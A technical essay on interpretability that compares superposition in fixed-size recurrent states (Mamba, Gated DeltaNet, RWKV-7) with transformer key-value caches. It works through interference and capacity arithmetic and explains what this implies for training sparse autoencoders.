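# Superposition in fixed-size recurrent states compared with transformer key-value caches

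## Recurrent states, key-value caches, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer stores a separate entry for every past token (a word or a piece of one) in its *key-value cache*, which grows with the text. A recurrent model such as Mamba or Gated DeltaNet instead keeps a single block of numbers, the *recurrent state*, which stays the same size however long the text is. Each new token changes the numbers in the block.

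Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, describe a model's activity in terms of *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is French or that a bracket is still open. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. Overlapping features are hard to separate by inspection, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to separate them. Most of this work has been on transformers. Does a fixed-size memory force more features to share dimensions, and do SAEs work worse on recurrent states as a result?

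In the 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Interdomain Attention* (2026), an attention layer adds 4,096 numbers to its cache at every token, while the recurrent layers in the comparison hold a fixed 524,288 numbers. The cache passes that size after 128 tokens, about a paragraph of text, and is a thousand times larger at 128,000 tokens. *KDA+* (2026), a paper on keeping recurrent states numerically stable, takes as given that a fixed-size state limits how much history a model can carry, and cites earlier work showing that no such state can reproduce arbitrary inputs word for word.

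But a limit on how much history a state can hold does not establish superposition, since a model short of room can instead leave features out or forget old tokens. Trained states may also not be full. *SPARE* (2026), a method for shrinking the memory of recurrent layers, starts from the observation that the state matrices have low-rank structure (a few directions account for most of their content) and replaces each matrix with a much narrower one. Transformers also have a fixed-width bottleneck, the vector that carries each token from layer to layer, and much of the SAE work on them studies that vector. The capacity argument is therefore incomplete, and few people have tried to complete it with measurements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of the field, still lists superposition in recurrent states among the questions that interpretability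 work on transformers has not addressed.

### How each kind of layer stores a token

The fixed-width vector is the *residual stream*, and recurrent models have one too. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back in. After any layer, the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, as Barez and colleagues describe for transformers. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions in the models of *Interdomain Attention*. Much of a model's computation is done on one token at a time. Information passes between tokens through attention in a transformer and through the recurrence in a recurrent model.

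An attention layer multiplies the residual-stream vector of token $t$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key and the value go into the cache and stay there. To produce its output, the layer compares the current query with every key in the cache and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}\, v_j$$

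Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Because of the exponential, a key that matches clearly better than the rest gets most of the weight. A layer runs several of these computations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own short keys and values. Each key and each value has 64 numbers, so 32 heads give the 4,096 numbers per token.

A recurrent layer computes queries, keys and values as well, but it does not file them separately. It multiplies the value and the key into a matrix, $v_t k_t^\top$, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of the value times the $b$-th number of the key. Then it adds that matrix to its state:

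$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The notation comes from *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) and, with small changes, covers all the recurrent models discussed here. The matrix $v_t k_t^\top$ is the token's *write*. Before writing, the layer shrinks the old state by multiplying it by the *forget gate* $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes for each token.

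What does summing the writes cost? Suppose for a moment that nothing decays ($\alpha_t = 1$) and that all keys have length one. Reading the state with the key of an earlier token $i$ gives

$$S_t k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The layer gets back $v_i$ plus *interference*, a bit of every other value whose key overlaps with $k_i$. If two keys have a dot product of 0.3, reading with the first returns $v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$. The interference is guaranteed to be zero only if the keys are orthogonal, and $d_k$ dimensions allow at most $d_k$ orthogonal keys. Yang and colleagues write that "memory collisions" become inevitable once the text is longer than $d_k$ tokens. Even a short text can exceed this limit. A head in RWKV-7, another recurrent model, has a state of 64 by 64 numbers, so $d_k$ is 64.

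Keys in a transformer's cache also overlap, but the cache stores each entry separately, and the exponential in softmax suppresses weak matches. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) put softmax attention and four recurrent designs into one notation. They note that plain summing into a recurrent state doesn't suppress weak matches this way, and they call interference between stored associations the central failure of this approach.

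Designers have two remedies, one of which is decay. With the forget gate below 1, a write from token $j$ is scaled by $\alpha_{j+1}\alpha_{j+2}\cdots\alpha_t$ by time $t$; at a constant 0.99, half of it is gone after 69 tokens. This makes room, but it shrinks every stored item, including the useful ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, criticize decay because it cannot remove only the value under one particular key.

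The other remedy is the *delta rule*, which does exactly that. Before writing, the layer looks up what the state currently returns for the new key and takes it out:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The writing strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta_t = 1$, reading with $k_t$ straight after the write returns exactly $v_t$, whatever the state held before. The write can still interfere with older items. Suppose a state holds only $v_1$ under $k_1$, and the next key, $k_2$, overlaps with $k_1$ by 0.3. After a delta write at full strength, reading with $k_2$ returns $v_2$, but reading with $k_1$ returns $0.91\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, which is slightly worse than the result of plain addition. The delta rule therefore shifts interference away from the newest item without eliminating it.

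Retrieval tests show the effects of both remedies. Yang and colleagues hid a pass-key in filler text and tested whether 1.3-billion-parameter models could repeat it. At 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2, which uses only decay, scored 30.4%. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay, scored 98.8%, and Gated DeltaNet, which uses both, scored 91.8%. When the models had to find a long random identifier instead, all three scored below 28% at 4,000 tokens.

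The four recurrent models most relevant to this question differ in what they do to the old state. *Mamba* (2023) introduced "selective" state-space models, fully recurrent layers whose decay depends on the current token. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) refined that layer into the faster Mamba-2 and showed that state-space models are closely related to attention. The update rules here follow the comparison by Peng and colleagues, rewritten with column vectors.

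| Model | Old state becomes | Token adds | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | $S_{t-1}$ with a separate decay factor for each entry | $v_t k_t^\top$, each row scaled by a step size | Every number in the state fades at its own rate |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t S_{t-1}$ | $v_t k_t^\top$ | The whole state of a head fades at one rate |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | One fading rate, plus erasure under the current key |
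| RWKV-7 | $S_{t-1}(\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) - \kappa_t (a_t \odot \kappa_t)^\top)$ | $v_t k_t^\top$ | A fading rate per key channel ($\alpha_t$ is a vector), and a removal key $\kappa_t$ that can differ from the key for writing |

In RWKV-7, the vector $a_t$ sets how strongly each channel erases, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Newer designs also add finer control over the state. Cerruti and colleagues describe Kimi Delta Attention as Gated DeltaNet with a separate fading rate for each channel, and Gated DeltaNet-2 adds separate gates for erasing and writing.

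### Superposition in two dimensions

The same arithmetic describes interference between stored tokens and interference between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made it standard to model each feature $i$ as having a direction $w_i$ in activation space. In this model, when several features are on, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The dot product of the activation with $w_i$ gives a reading of feature $i$.

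*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, three features in two dimensions. The features are represented by three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the three readouts are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If features can't be negative, a decoder can use a ReLU to set the negative readouts to zero and recover the input exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the readouts are $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-1$, so the decoder finds the right two features but at half their strength. When all three are on at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

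So it matters a great deal how many features are on at once. It also helps to have a measure of how much room each feature gets, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define one:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the square of the direction's overlap with itself, and the denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with every direction, including itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has $C_i = 1$, which means it has a whole dimension to itself. In the triangle, each feature has $C_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}) = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The three shares sum to 2, the number of dimensions, and in general the sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were rare enough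 (absent 90% of the time), the network arranged them as a pentagon, which gives each one a share of $\tfrac{2}{5}$.

When the features were common, however, the same network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, so the shares still sum to 2. Scherlis and colleagues explain that training allocates capacity according to how much a little more for each feature would reduce the error, and some features would reduce it too little to get any. In their own toy model, sharing dimensions helps only if the features' values have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution (rare, spiky features have high kurtosis). Below that, the model keeps as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest. A model with a small recurrent state can therefore drop features instead of superposing them, although people often say that a small memory forces superposition.

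Shi and colleagues include the distinction in their definition. Features are in superposition only if their directions overlap *and* a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Old tokens that have blurred together in a recurrent state beyond recovery would fail that test and count as lost. Papers on architecture also use the word more loosely. When Yang and colleagues write that a saturated state encodes a "superposition of multiple information pieces", they mean whole key-value pairs stored on top of one another, and a single pair may carry many features or hardly any.

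### What a sparse autoencoder does

In a toy model the feature directions are there to inspect. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and SAEs are a way of guessing. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is an *atom* of the dictionary, a direction that ideally corresponds to one of the model's features. An encoder (in the basic version, a learned matrix followed by a ReLU) computes the weights $f_i(x)$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. If the model builds its activations out of a few features at a time, the sparse description with the lowest loss should be the one that uses those features.

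The number of nonzero weights for a given input is the *L0*. The penalty controls the L0 only indirectly, and it also shrinks the weights of atoms that should be fully on. *TopK* SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest weights, setting the others to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for $k$. *JumpReLU* SAEs instead learn a threshold for each atom, leaving weights above it unchanged and setting the rest to zero. With TopK, the researcher picks the L0 in advance, so it is not evidence of how many features the model had active. If $k$ is set to 32 for both a transformer and a recurrent model, the L0 will be 32 for both.

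Some atoms never activate on any input. These are called *dead features*, because the literature usually calls atoms "features". They waste dictionary space and can make up most of the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial transformer model from Anthropic. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively, were dead. In all three, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token on average.

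Judging a dictionary is harder than training one. Researchers use several measures, which need not agree: reconstruction error, dead atoms, how well a short description predicts when an atom fires, and whether a second training run finds the same atoms. Training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their atoms, according to Barez and colleagues. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Any claim that SAEs do worse on recurrent models therefore needs to specify the measure used.

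### Three claims that people run together

The argument that fixed memory leads to bad SAEs contains three separate claims that are usually stated as one. Here $n$ is the number of features a model stores, $m$ is the number of dimensions it stores them in, and $s$ is the number of features present at once.

1. Recurrent states have a higher *storage load*, $n/m$.
2. Recurrent states have a higher *active count*, $s$.
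3. SAEs learn *worse dictionaries* from recurrent states.

A higher load does not imply a higher active count. If a layer with 100 dimensions goes from 200 features to 1,000, but only one is ever active at a time, the load rises from 2 to 10 while $s$ stays at 1. Roughly the same would be true of a recurrent layer whose forget gate stays close to zero. It may represent a very large number of features over a long text, but at any moment its state holds little besides the latest token. The active count can also be high when the load is low. For example, fifty features in fifty orthogonal dimensions may all be active at once, at a load of only 1.

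A higher active count need not ruin the dictionary. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 0.02. If five features of equal strength are active, the interference on any one of them is typically around 4% of the signal, and with ten it is around 7%. An SAE that allows somewhat more nonzero weights should still be able to recover the features. A large enough $s$ does real damage, but the threshold depends on $m$, $n$ and the recovery method, so knowing only that more features are active is not enough to predict whether recovery will fail.

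Dictionaries can also be bad for reasons unrelated to the model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of the same network, so the storage load and active count were identical for all three, but the share of dead atoms ranged from 2% to 65%. If an SAE on Mamba has more dead atoms than one on a transformer, the first thing to check is probably the training recipe, which was developed on transformers. A good dictionary is equally weak evidence of superposition, because SAEs can find interpretable features where there is none, as Barez and colleagues point out.

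### Three places to look

Studies of recurrent models also differ in which numbers they examine, and results from one place do not carry over to another.

Most SAEs are trained on the **residual stream**, or on the output that a layer adds to it. Comparison is easiest here, since a Mamba model and a transformer can have residual streams of the same width and the same SAE code runs on both. But a recurrent layer's output, $S_t q_t$, contains only the part of the state that the current query picks out, so an SAE trained on that output misses whatever else the state holds.

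A study can instead use a **single write**, $v_t k_t^\top$. In a head of RWKV-7's size, this matrix has 4,096 entries, all determined by the 128 numbers in the key and value. Like an entry in a key-value cache, it belongs to one token, so its active count reflects what that token contributes before any accumulation.

The **accumulated state**, $S_t$, is the sum of all the writes so far, each faded by its age. The fixed-size argument is mainly about this state. It may contain features from hundreds of tokens, and the same feature may appear in it along different directions depending on how long ago it arrived (*temporal superposition*). The $m$ in the storage load is ambiguous here. The matrix has 4,096 entries but can keep only 64 keys fully separate, so the load is 64 times higher with $m = 64$ than with $m = 4{,}096$.

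A transformer has a residual stream, and its cache entries correspond fairly well to single writes to a recurrent state. But it has no counterpart to the accumulated state $S_t$, because it doesn't add its entries together until a query arrives. An SAE trained on $S_t$ therefore has no obvious transformer equivalent, so anyone making a comparison has to choose what to compare it with.

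## The capacity argument: how much must share a fixed number of dimensions

Suppose a model has to keep $n(t)$ features after reading $t$ tokens, and $n(t)$ grows with $t$. A key-value cache also grows, so its storage load (features per dimension) can stay constant. A recurrent state always has $m$ dimensions, so its load, $n(t)/m$, has to rise. Whether this describes real models depends on how fast $n(t)$ grows, how big $m$ is, and how the layer handles old writes.

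### Does a longer text leave more to keep?

$n(t)$ might not keep growing as the text gets longer. "The text is French" is one feature whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand, and a model needs to record it only once. If most of what matters in a text were like this, $n(t)$ would level off and a fixed state would be enough.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured something close to $n(t)$. They split blocks of text from Wikipedia and pre-1919 books into halves. Using probabilities from a large transformer, LLaMA 3.1 405B, they estimated the mutual information between the halves, which is the number of bits of information the first half provides about the second. It grew as a power of the block's length, $L^\beta$, over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of $\beta$ that they review range from about 0.5 to 0.95. They also prove that a model can capture all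 of this information only if its memory grows at least as fast as $L^\beta$. A cache grows in proportion to $L$, which is fast enough for any $\beta$ up to 1, but a fixed-size state must fall short at some length.

If $\beta$ is below 1, the load of a cache falls as the text gets longer. Between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, the cache grows 100-fold, while the information grows 10-fold at $\beta = 0.5$ and 79-fold at $\beta = 0.95$. But the information is measured in bits, and a feature has no fixed number of bits, so the result supports the premise that $n(t)$ grows but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't give the length at which a particular state runs out of capacity.

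### How soon the cache overtakes the state

Take a recurrent layer with 16 heads, each with a 128-by-128 state. It holds $16 \times 128 \times 128 = 262{,}144$ numbers. An attention layer with 16 heads of width 128 stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for each head, or 4,096 numbers per token. Its cache reaches the size of the state at 64 tokens and is 16 times larger at 1,024. (The 128 tokens given earlier for *Interdomain Attention* come from a state twice this size.)

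If every token brings the same number of features to keep, the state's load after $t$ tokens is $t/64$ times the cache's. Below 64 tokens, the state has the lower load. At 16 tokens its load is a quarter of the cache's, and at 1,024 tokens it is 16 times the cache's.

These figures assume that every attention head has its own keys and values. In many transformers, several heads share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. With $g$ sets of keys and values, the layer adds $256g$ numbers per token, and the cache grows larger than the state at $1{,}024/g$ tokens.

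| Sets of keys and values | Numbers added per token | Cache overtakes the state at | Cache at 1,024 tokens, relative to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no sharing) | 4,096 | 64 tokens | 16 times |
| 4 | 1,024 | 256 tokens | 4 times |
| 2 | 512 | 512 tokens | 2 times |
| 1 (all heads share) | 256 | 1,024 tokens | equal |

Sharing, which has nothing to do with recurrence, moves the crossover by a factor of up to 16. It also raises the cache's own load, because a layer that has to keep the same features in 256 numbers per token instead of 4,096 packs them 16 times as densely at every length. Saying that a recurrent state is more crowded than a transformer's cache therefore means little without specifying which transformer.

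Capacity also depends on how much each number can hold. As Shi and colleagues point out, a fixed number of dimensions limits how many messages a memory can distinguish only if the precision of each dimension is also fixed. At 16 bits per number, the example state holds about 4.2 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so by this measure the state could store about 280,000 tokens verbatim. Recurrent layers store far fewer because they add their writes together and read them back with a matrix product, which uses bits inefficiently because the writes interfere.

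### What it costs to add items together

How big is the interference, $\sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$, when a layer reads item $i$? Assume plain addition with no decay, random keys of length one, and independent values with mean zero and equal length. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d_k$ dimensions is zero on average, and its square averages $1/d_k$. Because the values are independent, their contributions don't line up, so their squared lengths simply add:

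$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{noise} \rVert^2}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2} = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{E}\,(k_j \cdot k_i)^2 = \frac{t-1}{d_k}$$

With $d_k = 128$, the noise has about the same power as the signal at 128 tokens and about eight times as much at 1,024. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) get essentially the same ratio for normally distributed keys in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*. According to *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026), rapid degradation also starts at a length on the order of $d_k$.

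Zhong and colleagues repeat the calculation for softmax attention, leaving out the normalization. With the usual scaling, the noise ratio after $t$ tokens is about $t / \exp(2(\sqrt{d_k} - 1))$. For $d_k = 128$, the noise would match the signal only after about 900 million tokens, which for practical purposes is never. This estimate somewhat favors attention because it assumes a query that matches a stored key exactly. But the keys overlap just as much as in a recurrent state, so the whole difference comes from separate storage and the exponential.

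Training might arrange the keys better than random. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap among unit vectors that outnumber their dimensions. Applied to $t$ keys, it implies that the noise ratio, averaged over the stored items, is at least $t/d_k - 1$. The best possible arrangement therefore has no interference up to $d_k = 128$ items, and beyond that its noise ratio is only 1 lower than that of random keys (1 instead of 2 at 256 items, 7 instead of 8 at 1,024). *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reaches a matching limit, with the signal exceeding the noise only below $2d_k$ items.

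Real keys could also interfere with each other much more than random ones. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) includes a separate term for interference caused by the geometry of the stored items, such as keys that cluster together. If every pair of keys had a dot product of 0.3, each stored item would add 0.09 to the noise ratio instead of 0.008, and the noise would match the signal after 11 other items.

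The delta rule seems to do little to raise the total number of items a state can return. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small single-layer models to copy random tokens. At equal state size, all six recurrent designs came within about 6% of plain addition in the number of tokens they copied correctly. But the designs with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain addition did slightly better on the first 16.

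### How many items a sum can hold

Readout can still work when the noise is as strong as the signal, if it only has to identify the stored item from a known list. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) worked out the capacity for this kind of readout in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*.

Their network has $N$ neurons, and each of $D$ possible tokens has its own random code of $N$ numbers. At every step the network scrambles its state with a fixed matrix, for example one that permutes the neurons, and then adds the code of the new token. The number of scramblings an item has been through marks its position. To retrieve the token from $K$ steps ago, the reader undoes $K$ scramblings, compares the result with all $D$ codes and picks the best match. After $M$ tokens the signal-to-noise ratio, here a ratio of amplitudes, is

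$$s = \sqrt{N/M}$$

and for large $M$ the accuracy depends only on $s$ and $D$. The distribution of the random codes drops out. For a small error rate $\epsilon$, they derive the approximation $s^2 \approx 4\,[\ln(D-1) - \ln(2\epsilon)]$. With 27 tokens (the letters and a space) and 1% errors, this comes to about 29 neurons per stored letter, so 1,000 neurons hold about 35 letters. Twice as many neurons hold twice as many letters.

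A letter from this alphabet carries 4.75 bits, so the network stores about 0.17 bits per neuron at 1% errors. It can store more in total if more errors are acceptable. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for 27 tokens and about 0.5 for large vocabularies, and it stays between 0.3 and 0.5 as the number of items in the sum grows. At these maxima, many individual items are retrieved incorrectly. Frady and colleagues also trained the encoding and decoding matrices of a 1,000-neuron network by gradient descent, but the learned codes did no better than random ones.

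The capacity of a summed memory is proportional to its size, so a memory of fixed size can hold only a fixed number of items. This is the strongest version of the capacity argument that the theory supports, but a real recurrent layer might still avoid the conclusion in several ways.

### Forgetting caps the load

The calculations so far let every write survive at full strength. With a constant forget gate $\alpha$, a write that is $a$ tokens old has shrunk by a factor of $\alpha^a$, and its power by $\alpha^{2a}$. The powers of all the writes form a geometric series, so relative to a fresh item the noise can't exceed

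$$\frac{1}{d_k} \sum_{a=0}^{\infty} \alpha^{2a} = \frac{1}{d_k\,(1-\alpha^2)}$$

At $\alpha = 0.99$ and $d_k = 128$, this is 0.39 regardless of the text's length. Frady and colleagues find the same upper limit for networks whose state shrinks a little at each step.

But older items also fade, while the noise around them stays constant. At $\alpha = 0.99$, an item's power falls to the noise level after about 47 tokens, and after 100 tokens the noise has about three times the item's power.

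| Forget gate $\alpha$ | Noise relative to a fresh item | Age at which an item sinks to the level of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 15 tokens |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 47 tokens |
| 0.999 | 3.9 | below it from the start |
| 1 (no forgetting) | grows without limit | below it from the start, once the text passes about 130 tokens |

On an endless text with $d_k = 128$, no constant gate can keep an item readable for more than about 47 tokens by this standard. Faster decay makes items fade too soon, and slower decay lets too much noise build up.

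The forget gate is therefore a good argument against the claim that load rises without limit, but a weaker one against the claim that load is high, since a gate near 1 sets a high cap. It also lowers the load by discarding items, which doesn't help a model that needs them. In practice, gates vary from token to token, so a layer can hold its gate close to 1 through filler and preserve an earlier item. In Gated DeltaNet, however, the gate fades the whole state at once, so the model gives up part of the delta rule's selectivity, as Cerruti and colleagues note.

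Gates can also discard information that the state has room to store. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained larger single-layer models to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain addition got 91% of them right, while Kimi Delta Attention, with a state of the same size, got 48%. They attribute the difference to Kimi Delta Attention's channel-by-channel gates. In a substantial fraction of channels, training never brought the gate close enough to 1, so the layer kept erasing what it was supposed to copy.

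### A model may drop information instead

Chen and colleagues prove what a model would need to capture all the information in a long text, but a model doesn't have to keep everything that would be useful later. A model that falls short may just predict later tokens less well, without being crowded.

Their experiments fit this. On book text in sequences of 4,096 tokens, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well on early tokens, but the transformer did better on later ones. However, 4,096 tokens contain at most about 60,000 bits, so it seems unlikely that the Mamba model simply ran out of storage.

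Lindqvist and Orvieto have more direct evidence that ordinary training leaves room unused. They trained language models of about 340 million parameters and asked them to copy a passage of natural text, giving them the correct previous tokens at every step. At 2,048 tokens a transformer predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and a DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens the DeltaNet did barely better than the 50% it could get without having seen the passage at all. After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet got 99.8% right at 4,096 tokens. Its state was no bigger than before. (The fine-tuning badly hurt its ordinary predictions, which fell from 49% to 22% accuracy when there was nothing to copy.)

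Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that a language model does not learn this by itself because the training text rarely requires it. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample complete a rare word pair that appeared earlier in the same context. On those tokens, the recurrent models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss) higher than the transformer's, while on the rest it was about the same.

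A fixed-size memory can also be used fully without its items sharing any directions. Frady and colleagues describe networks that give each token its own block of neurons and shift the blocks along as new tokens arrive. These networks reach 1 bit per binary neuron, twice the best figure for a sum. They return the whole sequence perfectly until the neurons run out, and then retrieval collapses. Even slight noise ruins them, so they may not be a realistic model of what a trained layer does.

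I find this the most damaging objection. The copying results show that a recurrent model can lose track of a long text even when its state has plenty of room, so this failure doesn't prove that the state is overfull, though it is often taken as a sign of that. Small networks trained to remember also drop features in some conditions, so experiments are needed to tell whether a model crowds features together or drops some.

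### Cached vectors may be crowded too

A cache grows with each token, but each entry has a fixed width. In the example layer, each key and value has 128 numbers per head, and the layer computes all of a token's keys and values from that token's residual-stream vector. If that vector represents more features than it has dimensions, the entry may be in superposition even when the cache holds only one token. Softmax doesn't remove any overlap within the entry, because even when it picks out the right token sharply, attention returns that token's whole value vector.

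Entries can also be more crowded later in a sequence. By the middle layers of a transformer, attention has mixed information from other tokens into each residual-stream vector. The entry for token 5,000 may therefore summarize much of the preceding text in the same 4,096 numbers as the entry for token 5.

Recurrent layers, like transformer layers, compute keys and values of fixed width from a residual stream of fixed width, so both can have crowding within a single write. Recurrent layers also accumulate their writes in a fixed-size state $S_t$, which adds crowding between writes that a cache doesn't have. The capacity argument is therefore a reason to expect $S_t$ to become more crowded as the text goes on, but not to expect a Mamba model's residual stream to be more crowded than a transformer's. Researchers train most of their sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

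### A matrix state is large

The example state has 262,144 entries, while a residual stream of matching width (16 heads of 128 dimensions each) has 2,048. By raw count, the state could hold 128 residual-stream vectors without any two sharing an entry.

Each head's state can hold at most 128 items if the layer must recover value vectors exactly, because that requires keys that don't overlap. It can hold many more if a reader only has to identify which value was stored, which it can do by scoring each candidate $v$ with $v^\top S_t k_i$. A wrong stored pair adds $(v \cdot v_j)(k_j \cdot k_i)$ to the score, and for random unit vectors the square of this term averages $1/(d_v d_k)$, where $d_v$ is the number of dimensions in a value. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about $\sqrt{d_k d_v / t}$. This is the formula of Frady and colleagues, with the number of neurons replaced by the 16,384 entries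 in one head's state.

Other results on matrix memories agree that capacity goes with the number of entries, up to a logarithm:

- *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) considers the best possible $d \times d$ matrix for storing $n$ random pairs, even one chosen with all the pairs in view. For large $d$, the right answer can come out on top for every pair only if $d^2/(n \log n)$ is above 2. Taken at face value for $d = 128$, that allows about 1,160 pairs.
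- Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, analyze a simplified Mamba layer without gates or decay. The number of state entries it needs grows in proportion to the number of stored facts, times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and they prove that no design can do better than this. The result holds for typical texts, where interference terms partly cancel. Their guarantee for every possible text, including those where the terms all line up, takes a state that grows with the square of the number of facts.

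Trained models behave as the theory predicts. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave single-layer models lists of key-value pairs and tested how many they could recall. With $S$ entries in the state, the models recalled about $S/32$ pairs at a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and $S/36$ at 32,768, and dividing the entries differently among heads made little difference. Half the vocabulary served as values, so each recalled pair carries 12 bits at the smaller vocabulary and 14 at the larger. This gives 0.38 and 0.39 bits per entry, within the range that Frady and colleagues calculated for random codes. With a state as large as those in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

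At the rate of $S/36$, the example state would hold about 7,300 pairs. This raises the limit from a paragraph of text to a long article or more, but the limit is still fixed. The state may also hold fewer real writes than this, because each pair in these tests stands for a single token from a list, while a real write may carry many features at once.

The layer also has to spread its writes over the state's entries to use them all. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, prove that the rank of the state can't exceed the rank of its keys, the rank of its values or the number of tokens. If a head's keys span only 20 of 128 dimensions, the other 108 stay empty no matter how long the text is. Trained states tend to concentrate in few directions, so the effective $m$ may be much smaller than the nominal $m$.

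### The premises the argument needs

For $S_t$ to carry a higher load than a cache, the text must be longer than the crossover length. It must also keep adding features worth keeping, which the mutual information measurements make plausible. The forget gates must stay close enough to 1 for many writes to survive together, and training must have taught the model to keep features it could have dropped. These last two conditions depend on the trained weights, so counting dimensions cannot establish them. The copying experiments suggest that ordinary language-model training often fails to teach the model to keep such features.

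A higher load leads to superposition only if the surviving writes also outnumber the directions the layer actually uses and remain recoverable. If these conditions hold, the active count rises too, because every surviving write is part of the sum in $S_t$ at the same time. A residual stream, by contrast, can have directions for many features but use only a few of them on a given token.

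## Why more features active at once would make dictionary learning harder

An SAE can work even when features are in superposition. It is a fast approximation to *sparse coding*, the older problem of describing each data point as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary has more entries than the data has dimensions, so their directions overlap, but the problem is solvable because only a few entries are in use at once. A recurrent state could raise both the storage load, $n/m$, and the active count, $s$, but in the theory of sparse recovery, most of the added difficulty comes from $s$.

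### How many active features a decoder can separate

Suppose an observer knows the directions of all $n$ features, and $s$ of the features are active, with strengths between $-1$ and $1$. The simplest decoder reads each feature with one fixed dot product. Every other active feature adds an error no larger than its overlap with the direction being read. If the largest overlap between any two directions is $\mu$, the errors can add up to $s\mu$ if they share a sign. Among $n$ random directions in $m$ dimensions, $\mu$ is on the order of $\sqrt{\log n / m}$. Keeping the error below a tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore requires $m$ of order $s^2 \log n / \epsilon^2$.

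Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this width is enough and that no fixed linear readout can work with much less. Any such readout that works for every combination of $s$ features needs a width of at least order $\frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac{n}{s}$, even if its weights differ from the feature directions. In a narrower space, the readout for some feature must overlap noticeably with $2s$ other features. At least $s$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so when an input turns on those $s$ features, the errors add up and become too large.

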